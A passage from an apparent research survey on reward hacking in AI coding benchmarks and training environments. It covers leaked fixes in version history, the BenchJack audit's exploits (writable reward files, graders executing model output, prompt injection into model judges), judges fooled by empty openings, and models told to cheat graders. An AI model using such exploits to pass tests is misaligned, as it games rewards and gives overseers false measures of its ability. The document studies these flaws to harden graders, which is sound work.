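A larger test at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, showed the same pattern. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with a similar design. In 63% of the successful attempts, which accounted for about 55 points of the score, the model had retrieved the known fix. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell by only 14 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. That drop is the error in the benchmark score, but in training, every rewarded attempt that retrieved a fix could reinforce retrieval,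 even on tasks the model could have solved honestly. A developer should therefore count how often models use an exploit as well as how much the score drops without it.

Jain also found that the gap on SWE-bench Pro was under one point for Opus 4.6, an older model, and 20.7 points for Cursor's own Composer 2.5. GPT models generally had smaller gaps. Models also cheated more often when Cursor prompted them to keep working without stopping. A shared part that looks safe with one model and prompt may therefore need another check when either changes.

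An incomplete repair can also leave a whole family of environments flawed. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that the image-building code for a multilingual version of SWE-bench removed commits made after the task's starting point from Python projects, but for other languages it removed only the link to the online repository and left the local history intact. Removing the remaining later commits lowered Opus 4.7's score by 8 percentage points on 300 tasks, and none of the eight models tested scored higher afterwards. According to *Arctic-SWE*, the SWE-bench Verified images were clean by October 2026, but those for SWE-bench Pro still contained the fixes that models were asked to write.

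Developers disagree about how much commit history to remove. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) recommends keeping everything up to the starting commit, which real programmers would have. *Arctic-SWE* removes later history by deleting branches and other references, cutting links to remote copies, and purging commits that nothing points to any more. But *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) points out that when a bug is a regression, meaning that a change broke something that used to work, an older commit may already contain the answer. Its test environment therefore keeps only one commit. This is safer, but it keeps models from practicing legitimate uses of history, such as finding out why someone wrote a line of code.

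Cleaning the history doesn't stop a model from finding the same fix online. In Cursor's review, Opus 4.8 Max looked up the fix on the web in 57% of attempts and found it in the local history in 9%.

### The BenchJack audit

Published in May 2026, the audit by Wang and colleagues is the broadest attempt so far to find such flaws before models do. The researchers, based at the University of California, Berkeley, first reviewed known cases of reward hacking and sorted the causes into eight classes:

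| Flaw class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The model and the grader share a container, process or file system | SWE-bench Verified runs its tests in a container the patch can alter |
| Answers shipped with the test | The model can reach the reference answers | NetArena's public repository contains the answers to 5,000 questions |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs text from the model as code | AgentBench's database grader can run a submitted answer as a program |
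| Prompt injection into a model judge | The judge may read the model's answer as instructions | WebArena puts answers into the judge's prompt without any separator |
| Weak string matching | The grader accepts loose matches | Some WebArena tasks accept a long list that happens to include the answer |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The scoring code skips a check or passes by default | MLE-bench doesn't count certain grading errors as failures |
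| Trusting untrusted output | The grader believes results the model could have written | FrontierSWE reads its reward from a file the model can write |
| Excessive permissions | The model has access it doesn't need | AgentBench's database container has administrator rights and can control other containers |

The classes overlap, so the number of flaws in each is approximate. Wang and colleagues, for example, use the SWE-bench flaw to illustrate isolation failures, but they list trust in untrusted output as that benchmark's major flaw. Excessive permissions usually do little harm alone but make other flaws more serious.

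They then built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent through an audit. The agent in their experiments was Claude Code, and the audit had three main stages:

1. **Reconnaissance.** The agent reads the benchmark's code, finds the scoring functions, and maps where output from a model enters the grader. It also lists every task.
2. **Flaw scan.** The agent checks for each of the eight classes and records the location and severity of each flaw and the tasks it affects. Automatic code scanners help, for example by finding every place where a grader runs text as code. They are less useful for logic errors and judge prompts, which the agent has to read.
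3. **Exploit construction.** The agent writes an exploit, runs it, and revises it to work on as many tasks as possible. A separate check confirms that the exploit follows the rules.

The rules limited exploits to the information and actions available to a model during a task in a real evaluation. An exploit had to start the benchmark in the official way, use a normal or minimal agent scaffold, and leave the benchmark unedited beforehand.

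BenchJack found a working exploit for each of the ten benchmarks. Wang and colleagues describe the scores as near-perfect on nine of them, although the exploits did not solve a single task:

| Benchmark | Tasks passed | What the exploit relied on |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | Test reports that the patch could change |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | Test results and a parser that the patch could change |
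| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | A reward file the model could write |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 | Programs in the container that the test script later used |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | Results read from a computer the model controlled |
| WebArena | 812 of 812 | Answer files that the model's browser could open |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | A grader that ran the model's code in its own process |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | Hidden labels that the model could reconstruct from public data |
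| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | Test tools and a reward file in a shared container |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | Answers that one grader ran as code |

Some of the counts in Wang and colleagues' paper are inconsistent. Their list of benchmarks gives Terminal-Bench 89 tasks, but their results say the exploit passed all 241. They also say that only AgentBench fell below 90%, but the exploit passed 79 of 88 tasks on SkillsBench, which is 89.8%. The other nine failed because their containers did not start properly, so they are not evidence of better grading.

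### Flaws that affect one task or every task

BenchJack recorded 219 distinct flaws across the ten benchmarks. Most affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, probably because people write some files for a single task and a harness for all of them, but few parts that only some tasks share. The correlation r from the previous section is near 0 for a flaw in one task's files and near 1 for a flaw in the harness.

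Isolation failures were relatively few, but they could usually be exploited on every task. Remote code execution and gaps in evaluation logic were more common, but each case usually needed its own exploit, even after the agent had found the basic technique. The difference comes from how much an exploit depends on the task's content. A model that can write its own reward can ignore the task, while a model exploiting a gap in one scoring function has to tailor its output to what that function fails to check.

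Isolation failures and trust in untrusted output are each a major flaw in four of the ten benchmarks, more than any other class. Prompt injection and excessive permissions are not the major flaw in any of them.

The number of flaws is a poor guide to risk. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, 20 flaws that each affect one task put at most 4% of the tasks at risk, while a single isolation failure can put all 500 at risk. A developer with limited time should check the boundary between the model and the grader before reading individual test suites.

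The evidence for the split has two weaknesses. First, BenchJack instructed the agent to use the label "all_tasks" when a flaw affected the whole benchmark uniformly. The agent might also have used that label for a flaw that affected only most tasks, which would make the split look sharper than it is. Second, BenchJack recorded the 219 flaws during its scan, before testing any exploit. The ten exploits are stronger evidence, because the researchers ran them and counted the tasks that passed.

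### What AgentBench suggests about variety in graders

AgentBench has five types of task, and the exploit worked on only one, a set of 300 database tasks. The database grader sometimes treated a submitted answer as program code and ran it. This let one answer change the grader's comparison function so that every later database answer passed. The graders for the other four types had no flaw that the exploit could use, so all 603 of those tasks scored zero.

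If one rollout used a flaw of this kind to alter a grader process that many rollouts in a training run shared, honest failures would also earn reward. Training would then reinforce whatever those failed rollouts contained.

The exploit affected 33% of AgentBench tasks, while most of the other exploits affected every task in their benchmarks. This suggests that using different graders can contain an exploit. It doesn't show that the other 603 tasks were sound, because BenchJack looked for one simple exploit that affected as many tasks as possible and did not try to break each grader separately. After the researchers repaired the database grader, a new audit found an exploit for a different type of AgentBench task.

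Two other benchmarks in the audit also have varied graders, but the variety gave them little protection because each benchmark's graders all depended on a flawed part. WebArena has several ways of checking an answer, including text comparison, page addresses, page contents and a model judge. The exploit still passed all 812 tasks, mainly because the browser could open the files containing the expected answers. MLE-bench uses a separate metric for each of its 75 machine learning competitions, but the code that prepares their data always splits it the same way. Anyone with the original public data can repeat the split and recover the hidden labels.

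NetArena has three applications with different graders, but one application supplies 5,000 of its 5,030 tasks, so an exploit for that application alone has a reach of 99.4%. Variety in graders helps only if the families are reasonably balanced in size, and only against flaws in the graders themselves. The evidence for even this limited benefit is weak, because it comes from a low result on one benchmark, AgentBench, which differs from the others in many ways.

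### From benchmarks to training tasks

Benchmarks and training tasks often use the same software. FrontierSWE and SkillsBench both run on Harbor, and Reflection AI's command-line training tasks follow Harbor's format. IQuestLab's *IQuest-Coder-V1* says that its SWE-bench evaluation was based on R2E-Gym, the framework behind the pandas-heavy training pool described earlier. The *LEGO-RL* tasks contain copies of SWE-bench's grading procedure. The training tasks don't necessarily have the same flaws as the benchmarks, because a developer may have changed the permissions or separated the grader. But the developer can use the overlap to decide which flaws to test for first.

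The version-history leak is the clearest case of a flaw found in both. *Avalon-M1* reports that its environments for two training collections, SWE-Gym and OpenSWE, included each project's full history, including the fix. A third collection, SWE-smith, creates tasks by inserting a bug into working code. Its environment left the bug as an uncommitted change, so the model could use version control to see the change and undo it. The developers rebuilt every repository so that the model could reach nothing later than the task's commit.

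In one audit, 24 of 66 OpenSWE sessions downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub. In SWE-rebench V2, 11 of the 19 attempts that earned full reward did so through downloads rather than by fixing the bug. The samples are small.

Some evidence also suggests that training affects how often models use the leak. *Arctic-SWE* describes the behavior as "learned rather than incidental". *SWE-Master* (2026) blocked attempts to retrieve fixes throughout training and returned a warning each time. When its developers later lifted the restriction on Git commands, the model's score fell slightly. They attribute this to the model never having learned to exploit those commands. If they are right, closing a leak during training can also prevent the habit from forming, though a single comparison can't establish that.

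BenchJack's results are harder to apply to training. Its agent could study the grading code in advance, and its only goal was to maximize the score without doing the work. Wang and colleagues say that they did not show models using these exploits in normal evaluations, and that some of the exploits might be hard for a model to create. The audit shows that a flaw exists and how many tasks it affects, but it doesn't estimate the discovery rate, which the earlier calculations depended on. An exploit that requires replacing several system programs in the right order is unlikely to appear by accident even in 100 million rollouts. But a programmer might search the project history anyway, so a policy could come across a leaked fix very early in training.

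Training pools also mix more sources than any one benchmark does, so a flaw that affects every task in a benchmark may affect only one family of tasks in a pool. By the task counts in Wang and colleagues' list, a pool that combined the ten benchmarks would have 8,614 tasks. The SWE-bench Verified flaw would affect 5.8% of them, and the NetArena flaw 58%. Most real pools are less lopsided, but a developer can't know whether theirs is without the inventory. A benchmark's hack rate doesn't show how many tasks in the pool use the flawed part, so the developer still needs to count them.

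## Flaws inherited from generating models, common authors and model judges

Two graders that share no code can still accept the same wrong answer if the same model or group of people wrote them. Comparing files won't find such a flaw, so a developer has to look for mistakes that the model or group tends to repeat. The inventory shows which tasks use a given model judge, but the judge's weaknesses don't appear in the code. A response that the judge wrongly accepts on one question may also be accepted on thousands of others.

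### Graders that match text instead of running code

In the SWE-Universe pipeline, a model writes a grading script for each task, and Chen and colleagues run it on the project before and after the human fix. The script should fail on the buggy version and pass on the fixed one. If it doesn't, the model gets the result and tries again. This loop raised the success rate on held-out pull requests from 82.6% to 94%.

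A script can meet both conditions without running the project. One script for a Scala project used the text-search command grep to look for certain structures in the source files. Only the fixed version contained them, so the script could distinguish it from the buggy version. But a model in training could earn the reward by adding broken code that matches the search.

Chen and colleagues call such scripts hacks and use a language model to check every script for them. They tested nine models on 320 pull requests and measured success with and without the flagged scripts. The last column below shows the fraction by which measured success falls when the flagged scripts are excluded.

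| Model writing the graders | Told the two versions apart | Same, without flagged scripts | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 55.6% | 48.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.6% | 75.6% | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 77.8% | 8.5% |
| Qwen-Next-80A3, trained for this job | 82.5% | 78.4% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5% | 69.7% | 3.9% |

The other four models fell within the same range. All nine had the habit, so switching to another company's model would reduce the problem without removing it.

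The scripts all check by searching for text, but each searches for different text, so no single string would pass them all. A policy that can read a script can copy the text it searches for. Otherwise the policy has to guess, which is easier when the instruction names the function to add. How widely the exploit works therefore depends on what the model can read as well as on how many scripts match text.

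Qwen-Next-80A3 had one of the lowest rates, probably because Chen and colleagues trained it on builds that had passed the filter for hacks. But any text-matching script that the filter missed would have entered the training data as a good example. The same model served as the detector. If it misses one hack in ten, the rate in the table implies that about 4,600 of the 807,693 tasks have a grader that only matches text.

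A developer can test for this habit without using another model as a judge. For example, the developer can take the fixed project and make the repaired function crash on its first line, leaving the rest of its text unchanged. A grader that runs the function will fail the project, while one that only searches the source will still pass it.

Tests written by models can also be too strict. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes a repair loop in which a language model wrote new tests for weak tasks, and 61.9% of those tests failed on the correct patch. Running every test on the reference solution catches this error, but the Scala script would have passed that check.

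### Why a second model may miss the same flaw

A second model can catch what the first overlooked only if the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

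Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would choose the same ones more often than random choice predicts. But this doesn't explain all of the agreement. On the larger leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher when the two models came from the same company and 7.6 points higher when they had the same base architecture, with other factors held constant. More accurate models also agreed more on the questions they got wrong, even when they came from different companies. Developers tend to use their most accurate models to write and check tasks. Those models make fewer mistakes, but when one checks another's work, it is less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

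Evidence from programming is closer to the work of writing graders. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages. They dropped programs that failed basic tests and compared which of the remaining tests each program failed. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, independence predicts

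expected shared failures = F₁ × F₂ / T

For the average problem, about 66% of program pairs shared significantly more failures than this. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, the figure was 72%. A good test suite needs to cover edge cases, but a model that forgets one when writing a program may also forget it when writing tests.

Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. Changing the model helped somewhat. When Nogueira and colleagues combined five programs by majority vote, groups of programs from several models achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and groups from a single model achieved 24%. The models were well behind the best of late 2026, so the exact percentages may have changed.

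### When one model family writes, checks and solves the tasks

A model might write a sorting task whose tests omit capital letters. A second model from the same family then reviews the tests and finds nothing missing, and a third writes a program that mishandles capitals but passes. All three results suggest that the task is sound.

In the last step, many pipelines keep a task only if a strong model can solve it, which can increase the share of flawed tasks. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* reports that one such pipeline, Endless Terminals, gives a frontier model 16 attempts at each task and discards about half of the tasks because every attempt fails. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tasks, 50 have a flaw that the model uses, knowingly or not. If the model solves all 50 but only half of the sound tasks, the filter keeps 50 flawed tasks and 475 sound ones, which raises the flawed share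 from 5% to 9.5%. A second filter that removes tasks the model always solves would catch some of the flawed tasks, but not those whose flaw the model uses only sometimes.

Using a judge model's own answers as the standard adds another bias. When Kim and colleagues did this, the judge overestimated weaker models' accuracy, particularly for models from the same company, because shared mistakes counted as correct. It also underestimated stronger models by marking correct answers wrong. Training a policy on such rewards would teach it to repeat the judge's mistakes and penalize it for answering correctly where the judge is wrong.

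Developers can reduce the overlap by reviewing tasks with another company's model and by running checks that don't depend on a model's opinion, such as the crashing function. People also need to read a sample of the tasks that every model approved, since disagreements between models won't reveal a mistake that all the models share.

### How hacking passes from one model to the next

Attempts at generated tasks also become training data for later models. Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder-480B attempt their tasks, kept 500,000 attempts that passed the grading scripts and a further quality filter, and trained Qwen3-Next-80A3 to imitate them. If a grading script in such a pipeline accepts an exploit, the quality filter may miss it, and the later model would then be trained to imitate it.

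A few examples of hacking can be enough to pass the behavior from one model to another. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studies models that first learn from another model's attempts and then go through reinforcement learning in a setting where they can overwrite the test code. Gupta and Joshi (2026) summarize the results in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of grader errors. Only 1.2% of the example attempts contained hacking. Two of the six models trained on these attempts, both from the Qwen family, began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. The other four hacked little or not at all. Of eight models that went straight to reinforcement learning, two learned to hack, and their real performance stopped improving but did not collapse.

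The number of models was small, and a similar share hacked with and without the examples. The clearest difference was how badly the hacking models did afterwards. Removing example attempts that had earned reward without solving the problem eliminated the inherited hacking. A strict grader should therefore check the examples before a new model learns from them, because the original grader will accept them again.

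Quality control can preserve a habit in the same way. A model that has learned to treat text matching as adequate testing could write text-matching graders, approve those written by other models, and produce training examples for its successor. *Countdown-Code* supports the last of these steps, but its experiment did not test whether a model that hacks also writes or approves weaker graders.

### Independent authors, common mistakes

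Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The vote helps only if the versions fail on different inputs.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and didn't discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on one million random inputs. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry. *N-Version Programming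 with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it with AI.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had given an explanation in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, and people find the same ones hard. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen author's program fails on input x. Two authors who work separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

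chance that both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose there are 100 equally common inputs. If any given author's program has a 5% chance of failing on each input, two programs fail together 0.25% of the time. If instead half of all authors' programs fail on each of ten inputs and none fail on the other 90, each program still fails 5% of the time, but two programs fail together on 0.1 × 0.5², or 2.5%, of inputs. That is ten times as often, even though the authors worked independently.

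The same arithmetic applies to graders if the inputs are 100 possible tricks and a failure means that the grader accepts one. If authors miss five tricks each on average and the misses are evenly spread, each trick works on about 5% of tasks. If the misses are instead concentrated in ten tricks that each work on half the tasks, the average number of flaws per task is the same, but the best exploit works on ten times as many tasks.

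In the 2026 repetition, Ron and colleagues used 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language instead of students. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes on the million inputs. Even so, at least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake appeared across languages and agents. The specification required the smallest circle containing three points, but many programs calculated the circle passing through all three, which is larger when the points form an obtuse triangle.

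Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 per program to 131 per group, across all possible groups of three. But the worst group failed on 419 inputs, the same as the number of shared failures within each of the three languages, because voting only removed mistakes that a single program in the group made.

Language datasets written by crowd workers had a similar problem earlier. To build SNLI, a 2015 dataset of sentence pairs, workers read a sentence and wrote one that had to be true, one that might be true, and one that had to be false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences alone, without the originals. It identified the right category about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. Workers had used similar shortcuts, such as adding a negation to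 make a sentence false. A model could exploit those habits across the dataset without doing the intended task of comparing the two sentences.

None of these studies measured task authors, so they can't show how strongly those authors' flaws overlap. But authors at one firm often share guidelines, examples and reviewers, which could lead to shared flaws. If contractors quietly rely on a language model, the same model may also be writing tasks for different firms. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that "everyone" uses AI to generate website clones, and that the clones are buggy.

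A developer could measure this overlap by asking two authors to write graders for the same task and running 40 known wrong solutions through both. If one grader accepts 8 of them and the other accepts 10, they should have about 2 in common if their errors are independent. Finding 7 in common would be about 4.5 standard deviations above that. Some wrong solutions are hard for anyone to catch, so the developer should repeat the test with an author from another firm. If the overlap drops, common training or guidelines probably caused part of the original overlap. One task is too few to be conclusive, but repeating the comparison over 20 or 30 tasks would cost little relative to a typical contract.

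### Responses that fool a judge on any question

A model judge marks every task in its family, so a flaw in the judge can affect all of them. For questions with known answers, the judge usually reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, then outputs yes or no. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a serious failure of this method, which they discovered when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). They were openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with no solution after them, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, consistently marked them correct.

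They then tested ten such responses on a range of judges, using five sets of mathematical and general questions. The responses included single punctuation marks and a blank space. None contained an answer, so accepting any of them was an error.

| Judge | Average rate of false approval | Worst response and question set |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
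| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, trained as a judge | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The same response worked across subjects. Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer to 67% of the questions in the set with the widest range of subjects and 91% of grade-school arithmetic problems. If that judge graded 3,000 tasks in a pool of 10,000, the exploit would work on roughly 20% to 27% of the pool, however varied the questions were. Larger judges weren't reliably safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined accuracy and resistance to such responses better than those with 32 and 72 billion.

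All of these judges are now old, but in *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) found the same weakness in newer ones. They note that a yes-or-no verdict depends on whether the judge scores "yes" or "no" higher at a single point in its output. They searched for short phrases that change which word scores higher, building them from words the judge rated as likely so that a policy might plausibly produce them during training. For 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set, at least one phrase made the judge accept more than 90% of the wrong answers it had otherwise rejected.

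That figure is an upper bound, because each phrase replaced the whole response and a question counted if any phrase from a large collection worked. When Li and colleagues added the phrases to the end of a wrong solution, the average false approval rate was 58% for the most vulnerable judge and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges. A policy that still writes full solutions is therefore less likely to come across the exploit than one would expect from the upper bound.

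### What an exploitable judge does to training

The damage a judge's errors do depends on whether the model being trained can learn to trigger them, as well as on how often they occur. Gupta and Joshi distinguish such errors from random ones. In one experiment they review, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions left a model scoring 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. The model couldn't learn to cause those errors, so they mostly slowed it down. In another experiment, the grader accepted any response containing the word "python". That model ended up answering only 0.6% of questions correctly, compared with 85.6% under a sound grader.

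In that second experiment, the model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. It had better alternatives than the much weaker model had in the suggestion experiment by Soubki and colleagues.

Whether a policy finds a judge's weakness depends partly on chance. Li and colleagues trained ten copies of a policy on competition mathematics with the same unprotected judge, varying only the random starting conditions. Gupta and Joshi report that five collapsed into giving responses, most of them empty, that the judge wrongly approved. On grade-school problems, three of ten collapsed. A developer who trained only once could easily have concluded that the judge was safe.

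An agent trained by reinforcement learning with the grader of *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents in changing environments, learned to put increasingly complex code into the text it submitted. The code overwhelmed the model judge, which then approved wrong results. The exploit worked on search tasks, where one such submission was enough to succeed.

Damage can also build up without a collapse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers training on medical and science questions, with a judge checking each response against a list of criteria. With the weaker of two judges, the reward rose sharply, while the score from a panel of stronger models improved much less and then levelled off. Gupta and Joshi report that in the medical runs, the share of newly credited criteria that the response didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%. Training with the stronger judge showed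 no such trend. Before training, the stronger judge agreed with the panel 92% of the time and the weaker one 76% to 82%, but the stronger judge was much more expensive to run.

### Repairs to judges and later tests

Zhao and colleagues reduced false approvals by training a judge on more worthless answers. They started with 160,000 graded responses that had been used to train an existing judge. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 of the questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these sentences wrong. None of them matched the ten test responses. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the combined data, called Master-RM, had an average false approval rate of 0.1%, and its agreement with human graders stayed high.

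Two easier remedies were unreliable. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average false approval rate of Qwen2.5-72B from 67% to 51%, but raised that of Qwen2.5-7B from 13% to 40%. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt worked much better for mathematics, where comparing the response with the reference answer is usually enough. This cut the rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 88% to zero on grade-school problems, but only from 62% to 50% on one set of general questions. In general subjects, the judge often needs to see the question to understand the answer.

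Li and colleagues later tested Master-RM with new phrases. It accepted at least one of them as a correct answer on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the question set. Adding a phrase to a wrong solution never got that solution accepted. The repair therefore generalized well beyond the original ten responses, though not completely.

Gupta and Joshi also tested a repaired judge in training, which matters more because training can lead a policy to new weaknesses after the old ones are fixed. After they trained the judge Qwen3-30B to reject the phrases they had discovered, none of the 20 runs collapsed, compared with 8 of 20 before. But a new search still found phrases with false approval rates of 9% to 31% against repaired judges. They also note that the training result comes from a single pairing of policy and judge. Developers should repeat the search after repairing a judge, since resistance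 to the old attacks doesn't rule out new ones.

*Gaia2* instead added a check of the response's style that was the same for every task. This stopped the code exploit and prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments. All the tasks used one grader, so a single change covered them all.

### How much a panel of judges adds

Using several judges seems an obvious protection, but their votes are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label pairs of sentences for which 100 people had already given their opinions. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The formula for the effective number of tasks also works for judges:

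effective judges = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At this correlation, adding more judges could never make the panel worth more than 2.6 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that a different panel, of ten open-weight judges, was worth about 3.5 independent ones.

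Those studies measured ordinary mistakes, and judges may overlap more or less in the exploits that fool them. Results from Zhao and colleagues include cases of both low and high overlap. On competition mathematics, a blank response fooled General-Verifier on 66.8% of questions but Multi-sub RM, another specialized judge, on only 0.2%, so requiring both to approve would have blocked the exploit almost completely. The same blank response fooled Qwen2.5-72B on 70.0% of the questions and LLaMA3-70B on 92.4%. These two models come from different companies, but those rates mean that the response fooled both on at least 62% of the questions. Before relying on a panel, a developer should run known exploits against every judge and count how often all of them approve the same worthless response.

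## Testing how many tasks one exploit reaches

A list of flaws doesn't tell a developer which one to repair first. For that the developer needs the reach of each exploit, and the direct way to measure reach is to try the exploit on other tasks. The procedure below does this before training starts:

1. **Group the tasks into families**, using the inventory's columns for harness, base image, grader template and source.
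2. **Run trivial agents on every task.** One submits nothing, and others give the same answer every time.
3. **Attack a sample from each family** with a capable model that has instructions to earn the reward without doing the work.
4. **Replay every successful exploit** on other tasks, both in the family where it turned up and in the rest.
5. **Confirm the hits with a strict grader**, a second, harder-to-fool grader that never gives reward.
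6. **Rank the flaws by reach.**

Published audits cover most of these steps, though usually only one or two at a time.

### Agents that do nothing

The checklist by Wang and colleagues includes a test with an agent that gives only empty responses. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report how such an agent scored on τ-bench, where agents handle customer service for a simulated airline or shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counts these as solved if the agent leaves the database unchanged. The empty-response agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks, so a policy of that ability would have scored higher on them by doing nothing.

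An agent can also pass about 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks by printing the entire database, because these tasks accept any reply that contains the expected text.

The fault can also be in the harness. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a summarization task in WildClawBench where the agent read a chapter and stopped without writing anything. The harness's validity check marked the submission invalid, but the harness still gave it a perfect score.

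*Navital Gym* (2026), a suite of simulated Indian office and customer-service work, includes three trivial agents as a standard test. One submits nothing, one always refuses, and one always gives the most common answer. None of them should solve more than 25% of the tasks. On 50 tasks about UPI, India's instant-payment system, they solved 0, 0 and 2 respectively. The grader for customer support also requires a decision and a reason code, which it compares with an independently calculated answer. An agent therefore can't pass by declining a request without reading the order, which was possible in τ-bench.

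A 25% limit is loose for a training pool, though. In a pool of 12,000 tasks, a constant answer could earn reward on 3,000 of them without exceeding the limit. It is more useful to list the tasks that a trivial agent passes and check which parts they share. Tests with trivial agents also miss graders that are only too lenient. On *Navital Gym*'s public tasks about GST, India's goods and services tax, an agent that read everything but made two slips still scored 80%.

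The developer should run the reference solutions too, because a grader that rejects everything would also give the empty agent a zero. A check that every attempt passes is just as suspicious. Zhu and colleagues noticed such a check in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack web applications. One goal was to make the application contact a forbidden server, but the agents could contact that server themselves from the same network.

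### Attacking a sample

The largest public search for flaws that take some work to exploit is *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which covers command-line tasks. The researchers added an instruction to each task that told the model to look for ways to pass the grader without solving the task as intended. More than 40,000 attempts produced 395 candidate tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 then attacked the candidates more thoroughly, and the researchers confirmed 331 as hackable.

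| Collection | Tasks | Hackable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, original | 233 | 36 | 15.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 14 | 15.7% |
| Terminal-Bench Pro | 200 | 48 | 24.0% |
| OpenThoughts-TB-dev | 70 | 9 | 12.9% |
| SETA | 1,376 | 241 | 17.5% |
| Total, with overlaps | 1,968 | 348 | 17.7% |

Some tasks appear in two collections. Without the duplicates there are 1,860 tasks, of which the 331 make up 17.8%.

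Later papers by overlapping teams give other totals. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counts 323 hackable tasks out of 1,968, or 16%. It removes duplicates from the 323 but not from the 1,968, so the true share is about 17%. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) counts 409 out of 1,860, or 22%, including 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. All three papers report the same 3,632 confirmed hacks, so the totals probably differ because the researchers counted tasks differently, not because they ran new attacks.

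The second round had 6,289 attempts. The 3,632 hacks are individual attempts from that total, about 11 for each of the 331 tasks. Another 1,441 attempts earned no reward. In the remaining 1,216, the model solved the task properly despite the instruction to cheat, and 1,027 of those were by Opus 4.6. A developer shouldn't count an honest solution as a failed attack, because it doesn't show whether the grader can be fooled.

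The attackers in this audit couldn't read the grading code, which may have made a large difference. METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, reported in its 2025 post *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of its runs on one task suite, HCAST, and more than 43 times as often on another, RE-Bench, including in every run of one task. RE-Bench showed the model the entire scoring function, which METR suggests both made the function easier to bypass and prompted the model to try.

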